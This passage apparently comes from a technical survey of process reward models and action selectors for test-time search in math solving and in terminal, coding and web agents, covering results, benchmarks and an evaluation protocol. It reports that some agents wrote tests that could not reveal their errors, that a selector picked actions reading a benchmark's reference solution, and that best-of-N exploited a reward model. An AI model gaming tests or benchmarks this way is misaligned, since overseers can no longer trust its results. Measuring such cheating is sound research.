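Relying less on the scorer helped. Instead of always keeping the top eight of 64 candidates, the researchers sampled eight, giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance of being kept. This increased how often at least one valid path survived a selection by up to 2.0 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.8 on levels absent from training. On MATH, the best setting ignored the scores almost completely. One explanation is that the highest-scoring candidates often resemble each other and share a mistake, while a random choice is more varied. The researchers also tried completing each candidate once and using the same scorer to rate the finished solution. This worked best when the search ignored the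 original step score, but the gain on MATH was only 1.7 points. They did not measure how many more problems the full search would solve with either method.

### Matching the search to the problem

Search is most useful on problems that are hard but possible for the generator. If each attempt succeeds half of the time, eight attempts include a right answer 99.6% of the time, and pruning mainly risks discarding it. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, eight attempts include a right answer only 8% of the time, so guiding the generator towards better steps could help a lot. A selector cannot choose a necessary step that the generator never produces.

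In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed *compute-optimal* search, which uses the method and settings most likely to give a right answer to each problem within a fixed budget. To approximate this, they sampled 2,048 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, divided the problems into five groups by success rate, and found the best method for each group. They chose each group's method on half of its problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

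Snell and colleagues report that compute-optimal methods can be more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. The result for search guided by a PRM is weaker, as it nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation only at some budgets. On the hardest problems, extra computation of any kind helped very little. The figures also leave out the computation needed to estimate difficulty. Estimating it from 2,048 samples would take 32 times as much computation as solving the problem with a budget of 64 solutions. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a system could reuse the samples in its search.

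Liu, Gao and colleagues found that the best method also depends on the scorer and the generator. They tested generators with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on MATH and AIME 2024, with budgets of 4 to 256. Best-of-N usually beat search with the Math-Shepherd scorer and two similar ones, while search did better with stronger scorers. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, search with the weaker scorers did worse than a majority vote. For generators below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. For the 72-billion-parameter generator, best-of-N was best at every difficulty.

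This explains much of the apparent conflict with Yu and colleagues, who trained their PRM on Math-Shepherd's labels. Yu and colleagues applied one search procedure to every problem, whereas a compute-optimal system can switch to best-of-N when search does badly. The studies also used different measures. Snell and colleagues counted correct final answers, so repeated sampling got no credit for a right answer that the scorer failed to pick. They also trained their PRM on rollouts from the generator it scored, after finding that best-of-N easily exploited a PRM trained on PRM800K.

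A strong scorer doesn't guarantee that search will beat ranking whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate eight candidates per step. Greedy choice with a 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 66.6%, while ranking eight whole solutions with an ORM of the same size reached 66.5%. Greedy choice with their 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 63.5%, only one point above a majority vote.

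Systems can also vary the number of candidates they generate at each step of a solution. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) describes DREAM, which splits each step into a plan and its execution and selects among candidates for each separately. It stops generating candidates once enough of them score above a high threshold, and generates extra ones if none reaches a lower threshold. Generation stopped early for about 80% of steps on GSM8K but only about 5% on MATH, so the method reduced computation mostly on easy problems.

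Without the adaptive thresholds, DREAM reached 72.6% on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B and about 15,600 generated tokens per problem, compared with 51.4% for a majority vote with about 13,200. Its lead was about as large at one eighth of this budget, so these results show no crossover. But a majority vote doesn't use a scorer, and DREAM used one with 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the generator. Some of the 21-point lead would probably remain if the same scorer only ranked whole solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, DREAM reached 65.6%.

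*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods for using extra computation across eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. No method was best for every model and problem. The best method depended on the problem's difficulty, the compute budget and how each model's reasoning changed with length. A developer who replaces the generator therefore needs to repeat the comparison, even if the tasks stay the same.

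## Selecting actions in agents that use tools

When an agent installs a package or deletes a file, it changes the computer on which its next action runs. A selector therefore usually has to evaluate an action before its effects are known.

### What changes when a step acts on the world

Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues call an environment *non-serializable* if a program cannot save the environment's state at an arbitrary moment and restore it later (*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, 2025). Their main example is a Docker container, an isolated environment in which developers often run coding agents. One tool can save containers, but it does not reliably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes. Repeating the agent's actions in a fresh container is slow because it repeats every compilation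 and test run. It can also end in a different state, since some results depend on timing or on outside systems.

If a system cannot restore earlier states, it cannot carry out two actions from the same point and keep the better one. This rules out Monte Carlo tree search and makes rollout labels hard to collect, because eight rollouts from one step need eight copies of the state. A scorer for such an agent therefore has to learn mostly from complete recorded runs.

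An action can also fail without any warning. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, studied agents that analyse data by writing and running code, and call a mistake *silent* if the code runs normally but gives a wrong result. In one case, an agent had to map proposed roads and shade a risk zone of 5.5 km around them. The code ran and the program confirmed that it had saved the image. The scorer marked the step as correct even though the image did not show the zone.

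Scorers also make the opposite mistake of giving useful steps low scores. Another agent tried to load a file and examine its structure, but its code crashed because it referred to a field named "dataset" that the file did not have. Qiu and colleagues argue that such errors are often recoverable and even necessary, since the agent learns from them how the data is organised. General-purpose scorers nevertheless gave them low scores, even in runs that later reached the right answer. Code can also be wrong without crashing, so whether a step produces an error message is a poor guide to its value.

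These mistakes limit what a general scorer can add. On part of DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, Qiu and colleagues used three published scorers to choose among finished attempts by a 235-billion-parameter generator. With 16 attempts, ThinkPRM raised the success rate from 32.7% to 40.0%, but none of the three scorers did better than a majority vote.

DataPRM, the scorer built by Qiu and colleagues, has 4 billion parameters and can run code to inspect the data and the agent's files. It is trained with three labels instead of two so that it can distinguish a correctable exploratory error from a mistake that ruins the analysis. Qiu and colleagues report that choosing among attempts with DataPRM improved results by 11.28% on DABStep and by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks. But DataPRM judges a step along with its output, after the step has run, so it could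 detect that the zone is missing from a saved map but could not stop an agent from overwriting the original data.

Exploratory actions are a problem for value scores too, if the scorer discounts later rewards. Many reinforcement-learning methods multiply a reward by a factor γ for each step before it arrives. Suppose a coding agent can submit its fix now with a 60% chance of success, or first reproduce the bug and test the fix, which takes ten more steps and raises the chance to 80%. With γ = 1, testing is worth 0.80 and submitting 0.60. With γ = 0.95, testing is worth 0.80 × 0.95^10 = 0.48, so the selector submits.

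Zainullina and colleagues found this pattern when they trained scorers with different discount factors (γ). As γ approached 1, agents took more steps and solved more tasks. A manual reading of the runs showed that the agents were also less likely to skip reproducing the problem or testing the fix.

### Choosing each action or choosing among attempts

A system that cannot restore earlier states can still choose among candidate actions before carrying one out, or run several complete attempts in separate environments and choose one at the end.

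Selecting among whole attempts lets the scorer use the full record of each one, including error messages and test results. If each attempt runs in a disposable copy of the environment, discarding a bad attempt also discards its damage. But this method cannot improve an attempt in progress, and N attempts need N environments. Bhandari and colleagues point out that providing them is often impractical outside benchmarks, because an agent that works on a user's own machine has only that machine. Selecting each action needs only one environment and can prevent damage if the scorer predicts it.

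Zainullina and colleagues compared the two on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software. Their main generator was a version of Qwen2.5-72B that they had trained on successful runs. The scorer, built on LLaMA 3.1-70B, was trained on 80,000 complete runs, both successful and failed, to predict success. Each run was labeled with the generator version that produced it, because a step's value depends on which generator continues from it.

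The scorer was trained on a combination of two targets. One was the final result of the run, which is accurate on average but noisy, because a good action can precede an unrelated mistake. The other was the scorer's own estimate one step later, which varies less but can repeat the scorer's errors. A mixture weighted towards later results (λ = 0.7 in TD(λ)) gave better action choices than either target alone.

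The table shows the share of tasks solved. When choosing actions, the agent picked from four candidates at each step.

| Selection | Trained Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Each action | 26.8% | 27.2% |
| One of 5 attempts | 27.2% | 34.0% |
| Each action, then one of 5 attempts | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| One of 10 attempts | 31.3% | not tested |
| Each action, then one of 10 attempts | 41.7% | not tested |

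For the Qwen generator, choosing actions added 10.6 percentage points and choosing among five attempts added 11.0. Together they added 20.3, almost the full sum. This makes sense if the two methods correct different problems. Better actions raise the success rate of a typical attempt, and the attempts still differ enough that choosing among them helps. The gap between guided and unguided attempts narrowed as the number of attempts grew, so the gains from the two methods may overlap more with more attempts.

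With GPT-4o, selecting attempts helped more than twice as much as selecting actions. This may be because the scorer was not trained on GPT-4o's runs. Scoring an action halfway through a task requires predicting what that particular generator will do next, while scoring a finished attempt only requires judging whether the fix is right.

These gains were measured on only 50 tasks, so their exact sizes are uncertain. On the full benchmark, the Qwen generator solved 40.8% of tasks with eight candidates per action and 15 attempts, but the researchers did not report its unguided rate on the same tasks.

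*Terminal agents*, which work by typing commands, show a similar pattern. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for such work, on the TerminalBench-Lite benchmark. The unguided agent succeeded in 50.0% of runs. Choosing one of three attempts raised this to 55.1%, and choosing among eight candidates for every action, with a specially trained selector, raised it to 57.1%. Combining the two methods raised it to 66.3%, a larger gain than the two separate gains added together.

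Action selection also matched the result of choosing among five attempts, with about a third of the estimated token use. Combining it with three attempts used fewer tokens than generating seven unguided attempts, which reached only 59.2%.

Choosing among several attempts can lower success if the judge is too weak. When a 4-billion-parameter model both generated and judged the attempts, choosing one of three unguided attempts lowered success from 38.8% to 34.7%. When a trained selector had guided each attempt, the same judge raised success from 43.9% to 46.9%.

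The two methods also use computation in different places. Zainullina and colleagues argue that sampling extra actions adds little to the computation needed to run an agent, because most of it goes to reading the long history, which all the candidates share. But the scorer has to read that history too, and a scorer that writes out its reasoning adds more text at every turn.

### Selecting every turn with a stronger model

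Bhandari and colleagues tested whether a general language model can choose good actions without training as a scorer. They ran each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times. At every turn, the generator wrote four or eight candidate commands. The selector read the task, the history and all the candidates, but not the reasoning behind them, and returned the number of the one it judged most likely to make genuine progress. The agent carried out only that command.

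The generators were K2-Horizon, with 375 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6, with 35 billion. The selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were both stronger. In public tests with a different *harness* (the program that connects a model to the terminal), Kimi-K3 solves about 88% of these tasks by itself. For DeepSeek, Bhandari and colleagues give 82% in one place and 90% in another. The table shows pass rates over 356 attempts per selector. The separate rates are calculated from each selector's reported number of passing attempts.

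| Generator | Candidates | With Kimi-K3 | With DeepSeek | Both selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | – | – | 73.3% (no selector) |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 77.2% | 76.1% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | – | – | 47.5% (no selector) |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 53.1% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 58.1% | 52.2% | 55.2% |

Selection helped in every setting, but adding more candidates did not reliably improve results further. With K2-Horizon, eight candidates did worse than four by nine attempts out of 712, a difference that could easily be chance. With Qwen3.6, the whole gain from the extra candidates came from Kimi-K3. Two candidates per turn gave nearly the same results as no selection.

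The agents also took about 40% fewer turns with four candidates and about 50% fewer with eight. K2-Horizon's average, for example, fell from 69.5 turns to between 34 and 37 with eight candidates. Part of this reduction came from fitting more work into each turn, because the selectors tended to pick actions that chain several commands together.

Despite the shorter runs, the models wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the unguided generator. These figures exclude the full history that the selector reads at every turn, so the actual increase in computation is larger. Bhandari and colleagues describe the work as more of a thought experiment than a practical method.

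#### Where the gains came from

Selection reduced different kinds of failure in the two generators. Qwen3.6 often submitted wrong work, and choosing among eight candidates reduced this from 44.9% of attempts to 34.6%. K2-Horizon's wrong submissions hardly changed, going from 20.2% to 20.9%. It improved mainly because it ran out of room for text less often, with such failures falling from 4.2% of attempts to 0.1%. Another 1.5 points of its gain came from fewer "agent errors", but that category includes crashed test environments, so some of this improvement may have little to do with better choices.

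One task shows how a selector can end a long investigation. The agent had to write a C program that does the same thing as a given compiled program. In four unguided attempts, K2-Horizon never wrote the required file. In one of them, it drafted a nearly correct program elsewhere, then went back to studying the original until it filled its context window. In the guided attempt, the agent had worked out the algorithm by turn 47, but six of its eight candidate actions at that point continued the analysis. Kimi-K3 picked the only one that drafted the program, and the agent passed after 84 turns.

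The same preference for visible progress caused a failure on a task that Qwen3.6 had passed in all four unguided attempts. The agent had to merge user data and report conflicts under the names "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Five of the eight candidates wrote a script with the right names but did not run it. Kimi-K3 chose a candidate that used "a", "b" and "c" because it would run the script in the same step and allow "immediate verification". The script crashed, and the agent fixed the crash but not the names. The agent then wrote a test that used the same wrong names, so the test could not reveal the error. It passed, and the selector accepted the submission.

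The selectors chose edits and tests more often than a random choice among the same candidates would have, and they much less often chose actions that only read or inspect. This could be harmful, since reading is sometimes the best action. To look for such side effects, Bhandari and colleagues had a language model check 360 complete runs on 36 hard tasks for 28 kinds of bad behaviour.

The review found no significant increase in agents skipping code or documentation that they should have read. Looping on a failed action became 14 to 18 percentage points less common. Retrying without diagnosing the failure fell by 11 points for K2-Horizon and 22 for Qwen3.6. These improvements also appeared among failed runs. However, the reviewer was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, so it may have favoured the kinds of action that selector chose.

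The higher pass rates do not seem to come from cheating. Another automated review found that 17 of 2,300 passing attempts had obtained their result illegitimately, with similar rates for guided and unguided agents. In one of those attempts, on an ambiguous task, the selector (Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek) repeatedly picked actions that downloaded the benchmark's own files and read the reference solution. Selecting actions only for progress does not rule this out.

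### Does a stronger selector lend its own ability?

Kimi-K3 can solve most of the tasks on which it guided the other models, so the gains might come from its ability to solve those tasks rather than from a general benefit of comparing actions.

A selector can pass on some of that knowledge without writing a command. Picking one of eight candidates conveys at most three bits of information, so 34 turns convey at most about 100 bits. That is too little to specify a program but enough to steer the agent through a plan, as Kimi-K3 did when it moved K2-Horizon from analysis to writing. The selector still depends on the generator to propose each useful action and get its details right.

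Bhandari and colleagues did not test a selector as weak as the generator, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Kang and colleagues provide part of this comparison. They kept TMAX-9B as the generator, with eight candidates per action, and changed only the selector. Listwise selection takes one call per action, while comparing every pair takes 28.

| Selector | Method | Success on TerminalBench-Lite |
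|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B | Listwise | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B | Pairwise | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | Pairwise | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Listwise | 68.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI that is far stronger than TMAX-9B, added 18 points with the same listwise method, compared with one point for TMAX-9B. Both selectors used the same generator, so useful actions must often have been among the candidates, but TMAX-9B could not recognise them in a list. Most of the possible gain in this experiment therefore depended on the selector's ability.

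A generator can still improve by selecting among its own candidates. Pairwise selection by TMAX-9B raised its score by 4.8 points on TerminalBench-Lite and 5.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 550-billion-parameter Nemotron3 Ultra rose from 50.9% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by comparing its own candidates. Qwen3.6 started from a similar level and gained about as much from stronger selectors with four candidates. The models, harnesses and methods of comparison differ, but the result makes it doubtful that the selectors' greater ability explains all of the gain in the experiment by Bhandari and colleagues.

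For a developer who can use the stronger model freely, selection may not be the best use of it. Kimi-K3 alone reportedly solves about 88% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, while K2-Horizon with Kimi-K3 as selector solved 78%. Kimi-K3 also wrote about 67,000 tokens per attempt to guide K2-Horizon, nearly as many as the 72,000 K2-Horizon wrote in a whole unguided attempt. A fair test would give Kimi-K3 the same total token budget and have it do the task itself.

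#### Training a small selector to imitate a large one

Kang and colleagues tried to transfer the stronger model's judgement so that the agent would no longer need that model at run time. They collected about 117,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, with their reasoning, and trained a copy of TMAX-9B to reproduce them, a process called *distillation*. The agent used the trained copy only to select actions and the original to propose them.

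The distilled selector recovered 7.1 of the 18 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained, and the untrained selector recovered 4.8. The percentages are consistent with 98 tasks run three times each, which would make the distilled selector's lead seven runs out of 294. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the distilled selector scored slightly lower than the untrained one, 26.6% to 27.3%. But on TerminalBench-Lite, distillation also gained 2.4 points over self-selection with a 4-billion-parameter generator and 3.1 points with a 27-billion-parameter one, so it probably helps on tasks like those.

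Distillation raised the small selector's agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol about the best candidate from 38.5% to 57.8% of turns on stored runs of other tasks. Agreement fell from 68% in the first four turns of a run to 54% in turns 17 to 32. Another model reviewed the remaining disagreements. About two thirds of the cases it judged to be clear mistakes by the distilled selector concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. These reviews measure agreement with a strong model, which can also be wrong.

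The untrained model also wrote about 126,000 tokens per run for pairwise selection, compared with 600 for listwise selection. Much of this text may be unnecessary. When the 9-billion-parameter selectors named only the better candidate and gave no reasoning, the agent succeeded more often and used 21 to 24% fewer tokens in total. For the 4- and 27-billion-parameter selectors, however, leaving out the reasoning lowered the success rate.

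### Choosing actions on web pages

Web agents click, type and scroll, usually based on a screenshot. *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) tested a much smaller selector for these agents. The generator, a vision-language model, lists three candidate actions in one response. A frozen model turns the page, the task and each action into numbers, and a network with about 11 million parameters uses them to predict the action's value.

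The small network learned from 9,000 to 17,000 recorded runs for each generator. Its training needs only the actions that agents actually took, so it avoids the problem of restoring a web page to try the alternatives. For each recorded action, the target is

Q(s, a) = reward + γ · V(s′),

where s′ is the next page and V is a second learned estimate. The training makes V lean towards the better actions recorded from similar pages. With their setting for GPT-4.1, an estimate that is too low costs four times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The score therefore predicts how well the task could go if the agent continued with good choices, rather than with typical ones.

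The table shows the share of tasks solved on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 590 tasks on live websites in the version they used.

| Generator | One proposed action | Random choice from 3 | Trained value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

GPT-4.1's first proposal is usually its best, so choosing randomly among three proposals lowered its success rate by about ten points. A selector has to make up this loss before it can improve on the ordinary agent. Longer lists of candidates were no better, since those beyond the third were often fillers such as refreshing the page. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, the success rate was 53.9% with five candidates and 54.5% with eight.

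Biré and colleagues also replaced the value network with prompted models. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, GPT-4.1 as selector reached 54.3%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 52.2%, and the generator itself reached 44.6%. Stronger prompted models were better selectors, but the value network, which cannot browse the web itself, did at least as well as GPT-4.1. Training on records of which actions led to success can apparently replace general ability, if developers can record thousands of runs.

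Biré and colleagues conclude that the generator's proposals are the main limit on their method. They examined a flight-booking search on which the 7-billion-parameter agent always failed, and treated the actions in GPT-4.1's successful run as the right ones. The right action was missing from the candidates on about half of the steps. On another 36%, it was there but the network chose a different one, and on the remaining 14% the network chose correctly. So when the right action was available, the network picked it only about 27% of the time, less than the 33% expected from a random choice among three if only one was right. On this task, the network's choices were as much of a problem as the proposals. However, this is a single task, chosen because the agent failed on it, and there may have been other routes to the right flights.

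#### Predicting the effect before ranking

Many selection mistakes come from misjudging what an action will do, as Kang and colleagues found for terminal commands. A *world model* addresses this by predicting the result of each candidate action before the selector compares them. For example, it might describe the page that will appear after a click on a button.

Most earlier world models for the web learned to reproduce the next page, either as a summary or as its full structure. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) argues that this is the wrong goal for selecting actions. A summary can omit the detail that distinguishes two actions, and a full page can bury it in text that is the same after either action. For example, one candidate might sort a list of products by price and another by rating. The summary "The page shows a sorted list of products" is true of both results, so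 it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

The alternative training method rewards descriptions that tell the results of different actions apart:

1. The world model reads the task, the history, the current page and one action, and describes the expected result.
2. A separate language model, the judge, sees only this description and two real pages. One resulted from that action and the other from a different action on the same starting page.
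3. The world model earns a reward if the judge matches the description to the right page.

With the vague description above, the judge must choose at random, so the world model receives the reward half the time. The description "The cheapest product is now first" lets the judge find the right page every time. The method also adds a smaller reward for the correct output format.

Training needs real results for several actions from the same page, which a single run doesn't contain. The researchers got these results without restoring any earlier state, by merging recorded runs at the pages they shared. This gave 7,730 pages with more than one recorded action, from 2,839 runs.

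*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports that adding these descriptions made the ranking of candidate actions more accurate than judging the actions alone or with predictions from conventional world models. It also raised the share of tasks that an agent completed on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on simulated websites. The method is a reasonable way to address silent errors, but it learns only from what appears on the page. If an action sends a message or changes a setting without visibly changing the page, two different results can look the same, and the world model can't learn to tell them apart.

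## Measuring whether the selector helps

Researchers test whether the scorer finds errors, whether it correctly ranks candidates from the same partial solution, and whether the agent solves more tasks with the selector. The last test measures what users care about but takes the most computation, so developers often rely on one of the other two. A good result on either does not guarantee that the agent will solve more tasks.

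### Why the tests can disagree

Suppose half the problems in a test set are easy and half are hard. The generator's solutions are right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% of the time on the hard ones. A scorer that measures only a problem's difficulty might give 0.9 to every solution of an easy problem and 0.1 to every solution of a hard one. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classifies 90% of solutions correctly. But the candidates for any one problem all get the same score, so the selector picks among them at random and solves 50% of the problems, the same as the generator alone. With eight candidates per problem, an oracle selector, which picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, would solve 78%.

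A scorer can rank candidate steps correctly and still fail to detect errors. For example, a scorer that gives sound steps 0.9 and flawed steps 0.6 always ranks a sound step first when there is one, but a cutoff of 0.5 accepts every flawed step.

Tests of error-finding also tend to give the scorer a finished solution, in which a later contradiction can reveal an earlier mistake. A step selector has to score each candidate before its continuation exists. *GPRM* (2026) describes a scorer that uses later steps when scoring an earlier one. This requires no extra generation when the solution is already complete, but in step-by-step search the system has to complete the candidates before scoring them.

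A scorer that ranks well on a test may still add little to an agent. These tests often compare one right action with one wrong action. If a scorer prefers the right action in 90% of such pairs, and its errors are independent, it picks the one right action out of eight candidates only about 0.9^7 = 48% of the time. In a real run, the candidates may also all be wrong or nearly equivalent, and the selector's choices can lead the agent into situations the test did not cover.

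### Finding errors: ProcessBench and PRMBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind many of the F1 scores above, uses solutions from 12 generators. It began with 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, half of them with correct final answers. Because generators divide their text differently, a language model first split every solution into steps of similar size. Three people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise then looked for the first wrong step, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of solutions for which no three people agreed on the answer, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the hardest cases to judge.

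The F1 score combines the share of first mistakes that a scorer locates with the share of sound solutions that it accepts. If the scorer gives each step a number, researchers must also choose a cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues chose it using the GSM8K part of the benchmark, while Jia, Fang and colleagues used the MATH part. Small differences between published scores may partly reflect this choice.

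In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on ProcessBench and on their own benchmark, which applies the same method to 3,595 solutions in science and logic. The prompted models in the table reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | ProcessBench F1 | LSR-Ben F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 80.1 | 58.9 |
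| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 in the original ProcessBench tests. That is higher than any model here, though the original tests may have used different prompts from the ones here.

On mathematics, the best trained scorers come within a few points of much larger general models. Outside mathematics, they lose 40 points or more, while the general models lose 20 to 25. On LSR-Ben, the four best trained scorers overlooked the first mistake in an average of 53% of flawed solutions, compared with 27% for the four best prompted models. The trained scorers did worst on false claims about the subject itself, missing 67% of them. A high ProcessBench score is therefore weak evidence of how well a scorer would work in other settings, such as an agent that answers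 biology questions.

*PRMBench* (2025) tests scorers with artificial mistakes in solutions from PRM800K. According to Sun and colleagues, language models inserted errors of chosen types, and people checked that each error matched its type. The benchmark has more than 6,000 problems and 80,000 step labels, according to the survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, and it groups its tests under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Choosing the errors lets researchers see which types a scorer misses, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a generator makes itself.

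PRMBench scores are not comparable with ProcessBench scores. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the PRMBench score as the ordinary average of two F1 scores, one for flawed reasoning and one for sound reasoning. A scorer that accepts everything gets zero on ProcessBench but can get up to half the maximum on PRMBench. The paper also leaves out every scorer trained on PRM800K, because they may have learned from the solutions PRMBench is based on.

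### Ranking actions: ToolPRMBench

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a scorer can choose between two actions from the same state. Each of its 984 cases contains the history of a run, descriptions of the available tools, one correct action and one plausible but incorrect action. The score is the percentage of cases in which the scorer picks the correct action, so random choice gets 50%.

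The cases come from four existing benchmarks for agents that call tools, and the researchers built them using two methods. In the first, a model proposes an action partway through a reference run, and a proposal that differs in substance from the reference action becomes the incorrect alternative. In the second, an agent attempts the whole task, and a language model finds the first wrong action in each failed run and writes a correction. The first method can mislabel a valid alternative as wrong, and the second depends on the model finding the right step. Three language models therefore checked the labels, and people reviewed some of the cases on which they disagreed. On a sample of 100 checked cases, people agreed with the result 96% of the time.

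| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Math-Shepherd's scorer | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |

Math-Shepherd's scorer, which was trained on school and competition mathematics, ranks tool calls about as well as chance. ToolPRM-GRPO is a 4-billion-parameter scorer that Li and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on other cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox. Its lead comes entirely from BFCL. On GTA and ToolTalk, which supplied none of its training data, it averages 79%, compared with 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two other versions, trained to reproduce the labeled choices, averaged only 52% and 56% on those two benchmarks, below the 65% that the same model scored before any of this training.

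GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both do worse than chance on BFCL, even though both helped check the labels. To check a label, they had to say whether the labeled action was better than the alternative, which may have encouraged them to agree. General models may also overlook the rules of particular tools. In one BFCL case, the copy command works only on files in the current folder, so the correct action is to change folders first, while the incorrect one is to copy the files immediately. A scorer trained on similar cases can learn such rules.

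Li and colleagues also checked whether ranking accuracy predicts how many tasks an agent solves. They used various models as scorers for best-of-8 search on GTA and BFCL, and report a strong positive correlation between a model's accuracy on ToolPRMBench and the improvement from search. Models with less than 50% accuracy often made the results worse. This is evidence that ranking pairs correctly helps an agent, but the search used the same two benchmarks that supplied the test cases, so the result does not show that the relationship holds for other tasks.

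### What best-of-N accuracy leaves out

Many studies evaluate a scorer by letting it choose among N finished solutions and counting the right final answers. This measures something users want, but it gives full credit for a right answer that rests on a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues found that such solutions become common as problems get harder:

| Problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
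|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

Best-of-N accuracy counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even if some of its steps are wrong. Suppose a scorer chooses solutions with right answers on 80 of 100 problems like those in Omni-MATH. If its scores don't depend on whether the steps are correct, only about 39 of those 80 solutions will be free of wrong steps. A scorer that checks the steps might choose 80 solutions with right answers and no wrong steps, but best-of-N accuracy would be 80% for both. The scorer that checks steps can even have lower accuracy. If every candidate with a right answer relies on a wrong step, it may choose a solution whose only error is in the last line, where it makes the answer wrong.

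This is one reason the scorer trained on rollout labels did best in the earlier best-of-8 comparison and worst on ProcessBench. The percentages in the table come from 2024 generators with at most 72 billion parameters, so newer models may make such mistakes less often. Either way, researchers can have people check a sample of the chosen solutions and report the trace error rate alongside the accuracy.

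Best-of-N accuracy depends heavily on the generator. A system that reaches 90% accuracy with a scorer may have a generator that is already right 89% of the time, so the scorer would add only one percentage point.

### A protocol for comparing selectors

The survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues lists standard evaluation protocols among the field's open challenges. A reasonable test of a selector could work as follows:

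1. Generate the candidates once and give every selector the same pool. Choose any cutoff, and the rule for combining step scores, on separate problems.
2. Include a random selector and an oracle selector, which show how much the choice matters.
3. Include the best simple rule, such as always taking the generator's first proposal.
4. Compare the whole system with a baseline that uses the same amount of computation, such as a majority vote among more solutions or additional attempts by the agent. The count should include everything that the scorer reads and writes.
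5. Report an interval for each difference, calculated over tasks.
6. Report results separately for generators and kinds of task that were absent from the scorer's training.

The random and oracle selectors put the result on a common scale:

share of the oracle gain = (selector − random) / (oracle − random).

A share of zero means the selector does no better than chance, and 100% means it always finds the best candidate. The share is negative when the selector does worse than chance.

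Comparing selectors on the same pool of candidates is harder for step selection, because once two selectors choose different steps, their next candidates differ too. One fix is to save partial solutions from ordinary runs, generate N next steps for each, estimate the value of every step with rollouts, and compare the selectors on these saved choices. A separate test then has to run the complete agent with each selector. If the environment cannot restore earlier states, running the complete agent may be the only practical test.

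The confidence interval has to treat the task as the unit because attempts at the same task share its difficulty. A common method is the *bootstrap*. The researcher randomly draws a new set of tasks from the original ones, allowing repeats and keeping all attempts at each task together, then recalculates the difference between the two selectors. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

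Testing a scorer on new generators matters because it may depend on patterns specific to the generator it was trained on. This may be why the scorer built by Zainullina and colleagues helped GPT-4o less than it helped its training generator.

### A worked case: Reward Engine

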